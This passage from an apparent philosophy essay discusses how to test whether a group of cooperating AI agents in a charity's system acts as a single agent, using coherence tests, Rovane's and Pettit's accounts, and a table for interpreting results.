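Passing a coherence test is weaker evidence of single agency on Rovane's account than on the others, because a group can choose consistently without deliberating. A lead agent that ignores everyone, or five copies that agree from the start, would pass. Evidence of the unity she means would have to come from how the group uses its members' reasons. The tester could tell only the budget agent that the clinic's landlord is about to go bankrupt, then ask the group several questions that this fact affects, such as whether to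 fund the clinic or the well, whether the grant should last one year or five, and how much to keep in reserve. If the fact shapes all the answers sensibly, and the group can use it to explain them, the members are pooling their reasons. If it shapes only the answers where the budget agent happens to have the deciding vote, they are only counting votes.

### What a failure shows

Failing these tests doesn't show that something is not an agent. If it did, there would be few agents. The students in Baillon and colleagues' experiment often violated expected utility theory when they chose alone. People also reverse their choices when the wording changes, but nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants resisted decoys while isolated ants did not, yet Pettit counts both as agents.

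A failure may still be informative if the violations follow a pattern. The Russian couples who violated GARP as single consumers were all compatible with a model of two people who bargain, so two agents may describe them better than one. By the same reasoning, if the members of the charity's group are each consistent but their majority votes cycle, five agents and a voting rule would describe the group better than one inconsistent agent.

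However, a model with several agents can also fit one person. Aguiar and colleagues explain some inconsistent purchases by coalitions of "selves" inside a single shopper, without claiming that the shopper is really several people. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the number of agents in the model is the real number. With the charity's system, the tester has independent evidence of the number of agents, because each one can answer alone.

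How the group responds to a failure may reveal more than the failure itself. Tollefsen holds that a deliberator can be criticized for incoherence or inconsistency, and Rovane holds that being committed to unity means having reason to repair a lapse. So the tester can show the group the cycle in its choices and ask what it wants to do. If the vote created the cycle, the agents have to recognize it as the group's problem rather than any one member's.

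The tester should then ask new questions about a different set of projects. If the group has only reversed one answer, the cycles will return. If it has adopted a rule and keeps applying it, even after one agent has been replaced, it is achieving unity in Rovane's sense. If the group sees the cycle and doesn't fix it, the staff have little reason to treat its answers as the views of one agent, even if most of them are consistent.

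### Reading the results

A combination of results is more informative than any single score. The interpretations in this table assume that the tester has compared the group's choices with random choices and fixed the option descriptions in advance.

| Result | Reading it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The group is coherent and its members alone are not | The procedure creates an order that no member has, as in the ant colonies. This favours treating the group as the unit. | Averaging can make random choices look coherent, so run the same procedure on random agents. |
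| The group and its members share one coherent ranking | The ranking probably comes from the model or the instructions that the members share. | See whether the ranking survives when the members can't communicate. |
| The group is coherent only under a lead agent | The lead is the agent and the others advise it. | Change the advice and see whether the lead's choices change. |
| The group is coherent until its members' goals conflict | The members agreed, but had no way to settle a disagreement as one agent would. | Vary how firmly the agents hold their goals. |
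| The group stays coherent when goals conflict, and one goal predicts how it responds to new facts | One agent, on the causal account and by Pettit's standard of flexibility. | State the goal and the predictions before changing the facts. |
| The members are coherent and the group's choices cycle | Several agents joined by a voting rule. | Show the group the cycle and test it again on new projects. |
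| No trader can exploit the group, but its preferences have gaps | A committee with vetoes, which has no single utility function. | Offer exchanges in packages as well as one at a time. |
| The group's choices are coherent, but its effort doesn't follow them | A ranking that predicts answers and may not be a goal. | Confirm that the judges can detect greater effort. |
| The group keeps its plans only when it can see a record of them | A commitment, which counts towards agency for Pettit even if the preference has changed. | Repeat the test with the record deleted. |
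| The group's choices are inconsistent, but it corrects them and the correction lasts | An imperfect agent that is working towards unity in Rovane's sense. | Find out whether one agent made the correction for all of them. |
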